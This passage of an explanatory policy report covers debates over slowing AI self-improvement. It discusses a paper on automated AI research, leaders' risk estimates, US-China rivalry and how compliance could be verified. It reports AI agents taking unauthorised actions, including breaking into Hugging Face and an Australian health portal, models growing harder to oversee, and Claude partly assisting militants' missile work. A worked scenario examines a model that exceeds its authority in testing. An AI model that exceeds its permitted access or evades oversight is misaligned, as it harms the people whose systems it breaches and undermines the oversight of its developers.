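If the warnings are publicity, they should require little sacrifice from the company and come when it has something to sell. Tech Trenches argues that the timing fits, and lists warnings that fell close to a product launch or a financing event. The list goes back to 2019, when OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full and Amodei was leading the research team behind it. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone chose the dates. By 2026 Anthropic was releasing models so often that almost any essay would have appeared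 within a few weeks of one, so the timing is weak evidence.

Warnings about AI can also advertise a company's products. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic was replacing software it had bought with programs it had written faster with Claude's help. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, Mynavi News reports.

A company that wanted only to look impressive would probably have chosen a safer message than a warning about AI. Sanders has used the executives' fears to argue for a ban on superintelligence, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic is not a safe company. The warnings also began before there was much to advertise. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Alberto considers him mostly honest because he called for safety regulation long before he had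 the power to impose it. A sincere belief in AI's dangers can still help a business, and Anthropic has built much of its reputation on that belief.

The accusation about the share offering is the easiest to check against the dates. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing around 1 June, three days before it published an essay on AI that builds itself. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Part 2 of Amodei's case for pacing came out 11 days later.

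Amodei published Part 2 too late to raise the price of the offering. Before the sale, the company had disclosed the training delay to investors as a risk, and warned that its safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. The law requires such disclosures, but they were unlikely to attract investors. The shares rose by about 7% on the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused.

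METR's November report, which appeared two weeks before the listing, is harder to classify. People who fear recursive self-improvement read its main finding as a warning, and an investor could read it as a reason to buy. METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic had invited the study and would have known that its findings could be read both ways.

Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend the training delay will be more revealing, because by then its shareholders will be watching the cost of each extra week and a competitor may well have released a better model.

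## The disagreements that separate the positions

People who want to slow AI agree more about the danger than about the remedy. In late September 2026, for example, Hinton and Pachocki signed the same paper on AI that builds AI, but they ask for quite different things.

### A paper that both sides could sign

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They are concerned about recursive self-improvement by huge numbers of automated researchers running at once. They estimate that if these systems matched human experts at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies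 now employ.

Discoveries also get harder to make as a field matures. The pace of progress depends on what the paper calls *r*, the return to research effort. Progress slows over time if *r* is below 1, stays steady at 1, and accelerates above 1. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about 18 months.

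That condition is very uncertain, because the estimates rest on limited data and progress could stall if experiments need ever more computing power. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

The paper urges governments to consider mandatory reporting, auditors inside AI companies, and limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It sets no figure for such a limit and does not call for a ban, which helps explain why Hinton and Pachocki could both sign. It also warns that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

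The paper is better evidence of agreement among scientists than among companies. InfoCom notes that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity. No author lists Google, Meta or xAI as an affiliation, and none of the chief executives signed.

### Which harm comes first?

Chan and colleagues discuss three dangers without ranking them: change too fast for society to handle, loss of control, and concentration of power. The leaders rank the dangers and choose remedies to match. Wozniak worries most about fraud, so he wants labels and human responsibility. Amodei and Pachocki now put more weight on loss of control, which gives them a reason to restrain work inside the companies. Altman also fears a single dominant developer, while Sacks is more afraid of a powerful regulator.

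New evidence for both misuse and misalignment emerged in 2026. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude while writing guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude refused many requests but answered some, and the group came back for help after a test failed. They did not manage to develop the weapons. Better safeguards on Claude might have stopped them sooner, but training the next model more slowly would not have, because they were using one already on sale.

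The Hugging Face break-in supports the opposite ranking, since the agents were inside OpenAI and no customer had misused them. Britain's AI Security Institute has since documented further unauthorised online actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Neither human misuse nor agents acting on their own have yet caused a catastrophe, so any ranking of the two risks is still a forecast. A major attack that investigators could clearly trace to a criminal or to an agent acting on its own would be much stronger evidence.

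The order does not matter for some defences. Introducing Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the economist Noah Smith says he fears viruses designed with AI and thinks that whether a person or an AI releases them may be a secondary question. Vaccines and secure laboratories would help in either case.

### Do higher probabilities go with stronger demands?

Many of the leaders have put a number on the chance of catastrophe. The numbers are personal judgments, and they cover different events.

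| Person | Estimate | When | What it covers | What the person asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Over 90% | November 2024 | Catastrophe from AI, no period given | A ban on superintelligence |
| Jacob Coxon | Over 50% | October 2026 | Loss of control on the present course | A slowdown |
| Emad Mostaque | 50% | December 2024 | Catastrophe from AI, no period given | Decentralised AI |
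| Dario Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | Pacing, since September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | December 2024 | Human extinction within 30 years | A slowdown and a prohibition |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | Reported in 2026 | Human extinction, no period given | Testing by rivals |
| Vitalik Buterin | 12% | August 2025 | Catastrophe from AI, no period given | Liability, then a cut in computing power if needed |
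| Sam Altman | Above zero | October 2025 | Not defined | Pacing and limits on capability |
| Demis Hassabis | Above zero | February 2024 | Not defined | Testing, and a slowdown if necessary |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | April 2024 | Human extinction | No slowdown |
| Marc Andreessen | 0% | By 2024 | Catastrophe from AI, no period given | No slowdown |

The leaders' estimates of the risk of disaster match the policies they want only at the extremes. Leahy is nearly certain of disaster and wants a ban, while LeCun and Andreessen see almost no risk and oppose limits. Among those in between, Musk and Hinton give the same range, but Musk wants companies to check each other's models and Hinton wants a prohibition. Mostaque's estimate is about four times Buterin's, yet Buterin designed a way to switch off most of the world's AI chips. Amodei gave his estimate a year before he called for pacing,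 and still favoured limited rules in the meantime.

Whether leaders call for a slowdown depends on how much they think it would help, as well as on how large they think the danger is. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20%. If one thinks a slowdown would cut it to 10% and the other thinks it would cut it only to 19%, only the first has a strong reason to ask for one. Musk believes nobody can stop AI, so even a high estimate of the risk gives him little reason to try.

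The figures are also less firm than they look. In June 2024 Hinton said his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10% to 20% to account for other people's views. The higher figure would place him next to Mostaque in the table. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power within 100 years, but the median was only 5%. Musk and Hinton are therefore somewhat more worried than a typical researcher was then.

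### Can extra time make AI safer?

Amodei's case for pacing assumes that researchers can learn something useful from present models and that the lessons will hold for stronger ones. He supports the first assumption by calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The second is harder to support, because a stronger model may fail in a new way.

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. Extra time could therefore be more useful than it was in 2023, if companies use their models for safety while holding back other work. But they also report that recent models have become harder to oversee.

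Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the need for a special delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They would use those decades to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. If they are right, strict limits designed for superintelligence could make things much worse, for example by adding to inequality.

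Slow adoption protects less against a model that is still inside a laboratory, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. But the damage was limited, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep control.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take a position between the two. They want the government to prepare ways to slow automated AI research, choosing steps that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. They don't ask for a slowdown now, because it could delay new medicines and other benefits.

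Anthropic's delay is a small test of Amodei's view. The time was useful if the company publishes what it fixed during those weeks and evaluators find that the next model fails less often in the same ways. If the old faults return in a stronger model, a longer delay of the same kind may not help much either.

### Can anyone slow down while rivals continue?

Sacks and Zuckerberg think a company can slow down alone. Anthropic assumed the opposite in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause. The dispute is partly about how long the delay lasts. The leading American companies are so close together that one might survive a six-week delay but lose its lead in a year-long one. Sales figures and test scores after Anthropic's delay will provide some evidence, though one company's experience can't show what would happen to the others.

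The argument over whether countries should slow down is almost entirely about China. Amodei wants the United States to slow down only as much as it can without China overtaking it. How much that is depends on the size of the American lead, which people disagree about.

#### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the US lead over China differ. Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months at most. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are by some measures just as capable and often cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four months, which is also a rough guide to China's position because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei's estimate, especially when judged by whether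 China would push the frontier forward itself.

Catching up can be much easier than going first. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts at *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies if they depend heavily on distillation, but if they can advance just as fast without it, the United States could lose its lead during a one-year pause. Public estimates of the lead don't distinguish between these cases, so a government can't use them to work out how long it could pause without losing the lead.

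#### Export controls

Amodei supported export controls before he supported pacing. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that some people took as proof that advanced chips no longer mattered. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview with Schneider, Amodei replied that the cost of a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. He expected companies, probably including DeepSeek, to spend much more on stronger models. If so, a country still needs a great many chips to reach the frontier, even as last year's abilities get cheaper.

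He now wants action against chip smuggling and Chinese developers' use of data centres outside China, and he backs three bills on chips. According to The Indian Express, he believes a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits.

That timetable fits badly with his warning that the disaster he fears most could come within a year, because an agreement three years away might come too late. He does propose narrower deals first, such as testing powerful models before release and banning AI help with biological weapons. But he leaves more ambitious measures for later, including the speed limit on AI that improves AI.

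A wider lead could also make China less willing to cooperate. Chan and colleagues warn that if one state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals might threaten or attack it first. Export controls can therefore give the United States time to slow down, but they can also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. It would help to know whether China's progress slows under tighter controls, and whether Beijing then offers more in negotiations or less.

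#### Beijing's response

China answered Amodei within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that an editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto attributes that phrase to President Xi Jinping, which makes the rejection sound more final than it was.

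Chinese officials have warned about AI too. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Beijing's complaints were mainly about American dominance and the chip controls, and they do not show that it would refuse to slow down on equal terms. Amodei's plan does not test whether Beijing would agree to such terms, because it combines the offer of cooperation with the controls.

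#### The dialogue agreed in September

Trump and Xi agreed at their summit in late September to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" as a term for AI, so despite the name, the talks cover existing systems as well as hypothetical ones.

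The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing valued the talks. But the White House gave no start date for the channel, and InfoCom found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the countries to share good practice on testing models before release. In the quoted remarks, he does not mention limits on how fast either country develops AI.

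Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use the planned channel between the two governments would be an AI agent from one country breaking into websites in the other. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already breached one of its government's health data portals. Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

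The same reporting rules could later help verify a slowdown. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is less hopeful, and thinks the summit's results may already be close to the most that the two countries' relationship allows. For now, the channel is a way to keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but it gives neither country a reason to believe that the other has slowed down.

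### Who can check compliance?

Amodei relies on evaluators inside the companies, Musk on rivals, and Hassabis on an industry body. Huang and Zuckerberg put more trust in customers and the courts. They disagree mainly about where evidence of danger will appear. Much of the information about automated AI research exists only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws do not cover that research adequately or do not specify which measurements to report.

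Inside access has limits too. Mowshowitz doubts that written risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law while keeping a separate policy of its own, and thinks other companies could also write what the law requires without changing much. The best evidence that embedded evaluators work would be their finding a serious fault that the company had missed or hidden. A long run of favourable reports would be harder to interpret, because it could result from either the company's good behaviour or the evaluators' poor access.

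Checking another country is harder, but even people who oppose a slowdown might support some preparation. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation RAND, which recommends that the United States keep its options open while the path to superintelligence is uncertain. The study's recommendations include building technology to verify possible agreements, which a government can do without deciding whether it wants one.

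### Who decides when restraint ends?

Under Altman's and Pachocki's promises, the company decides when it can safely continue. Amodei's law would leave the decision to a qualified agency, and the 2025 statement that Hinton signed leaves it to scientists and the public. Buterin's proposed pause would end after a year or two.

Each way of deciding when to resume development assumes that some mistakes are worse than others. A company loses money every week it waits, so it is more likely to resume too early. An official who allows a disaster will probably get more blame than one who delays a cure, so a government agency may wait too long. It may also favour a politically friendly company. Scientists have less to gain from resuming too early or too late, but they may never agree. A fixed date doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but the danger may remain when the pause ends.

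Records of past decisions could reveal some of these biases, for instance if outside tests repeatedly found faults after companies had said a repair was complete. Even with such records, people would have to decide how many delayed cures to accept in order to avoid one disaster.

### A worked case: the model that exceeds its authority

Suppose a company has finished a model that takes unauthorised actions in testing, and its closest rival is two months behind. The scenario resembles the release that OpenAI cancelled in September. None of the leaders has written about this exact scenario, so every answer in the table is an inference from the text of the position.

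| Position | Release the model? | Use it inside the company? | What about the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (Leahy's group) | No | No, if it can break out of its environment | The same ban applies |
| Hinton | Probably not | Unclear, as the prohibition covers only superintelligence | Governments should slow it too |
| Amodei's proposed law | Not until it is safe enough | Officials could block it; otherwise a wait of 60–90 days before it helps build a successor | Must meet the same rules |
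| Altman and Pachocki | Not until OpenAI thinks it is safe | OpenAI decides | Joins common limits, if companies agree on them |
| Hassabis | Not in the United States, once testing is mandatory | Not covered | Must pass the same tests |
| Musk | Not before rivals have examined it | Not covered | Helps to examine the model |
| Zuckerberg and Sacks | The company should hold it back in its own interest | The company decides | Free to continue |

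Most of the positions would keep the model off the market, at least for a while. Even Zuckerberg expects customers to reject an agent that ignores instructions. Andreessen would oppose a legal ban, but his argument doesn't imply that a company must sell a faulty product. Gates's proposal for mandatory monitoring applies only if the model can design molecules, so it may not apply here.

They differ more over internal use. Musk's and Hassabis's plans would let the company keep using the model to build a successor, while Amodei's would not, at least during the waiting period.

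A common rule could preserve the company's two-month lead. Suppose the company fixes the fault during a 60-day wait and the rival finishes an equally capable model on day 60. Without a rule for the rival, both could start using their new models for research that day, and the company would lose its lead. If the rival also had to wait 60 days, it could not start until day 120, two months after the company. The law would slow both without changing their order, as Amodei hopes.

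That works only if the rival is subject to the law. A Chinese company that sold nothing in the United States could start on day 60. If officials had extended the American company's wait to 90 days, the Chinese company would be a month ahead. Supporters of export controls would try to keep Chinese companies more than two months behind. Supporters of a treaty would try to make the Chinese company wait too.

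The case also assumes that someone outside the company knows about the failed test. The rival would find out under Musk's plan, but nobody outside would need to know under Sacks's approach. Under President Trump's June order, which rules out licensing, federal officials could find the same fault, but the company could still release the model.
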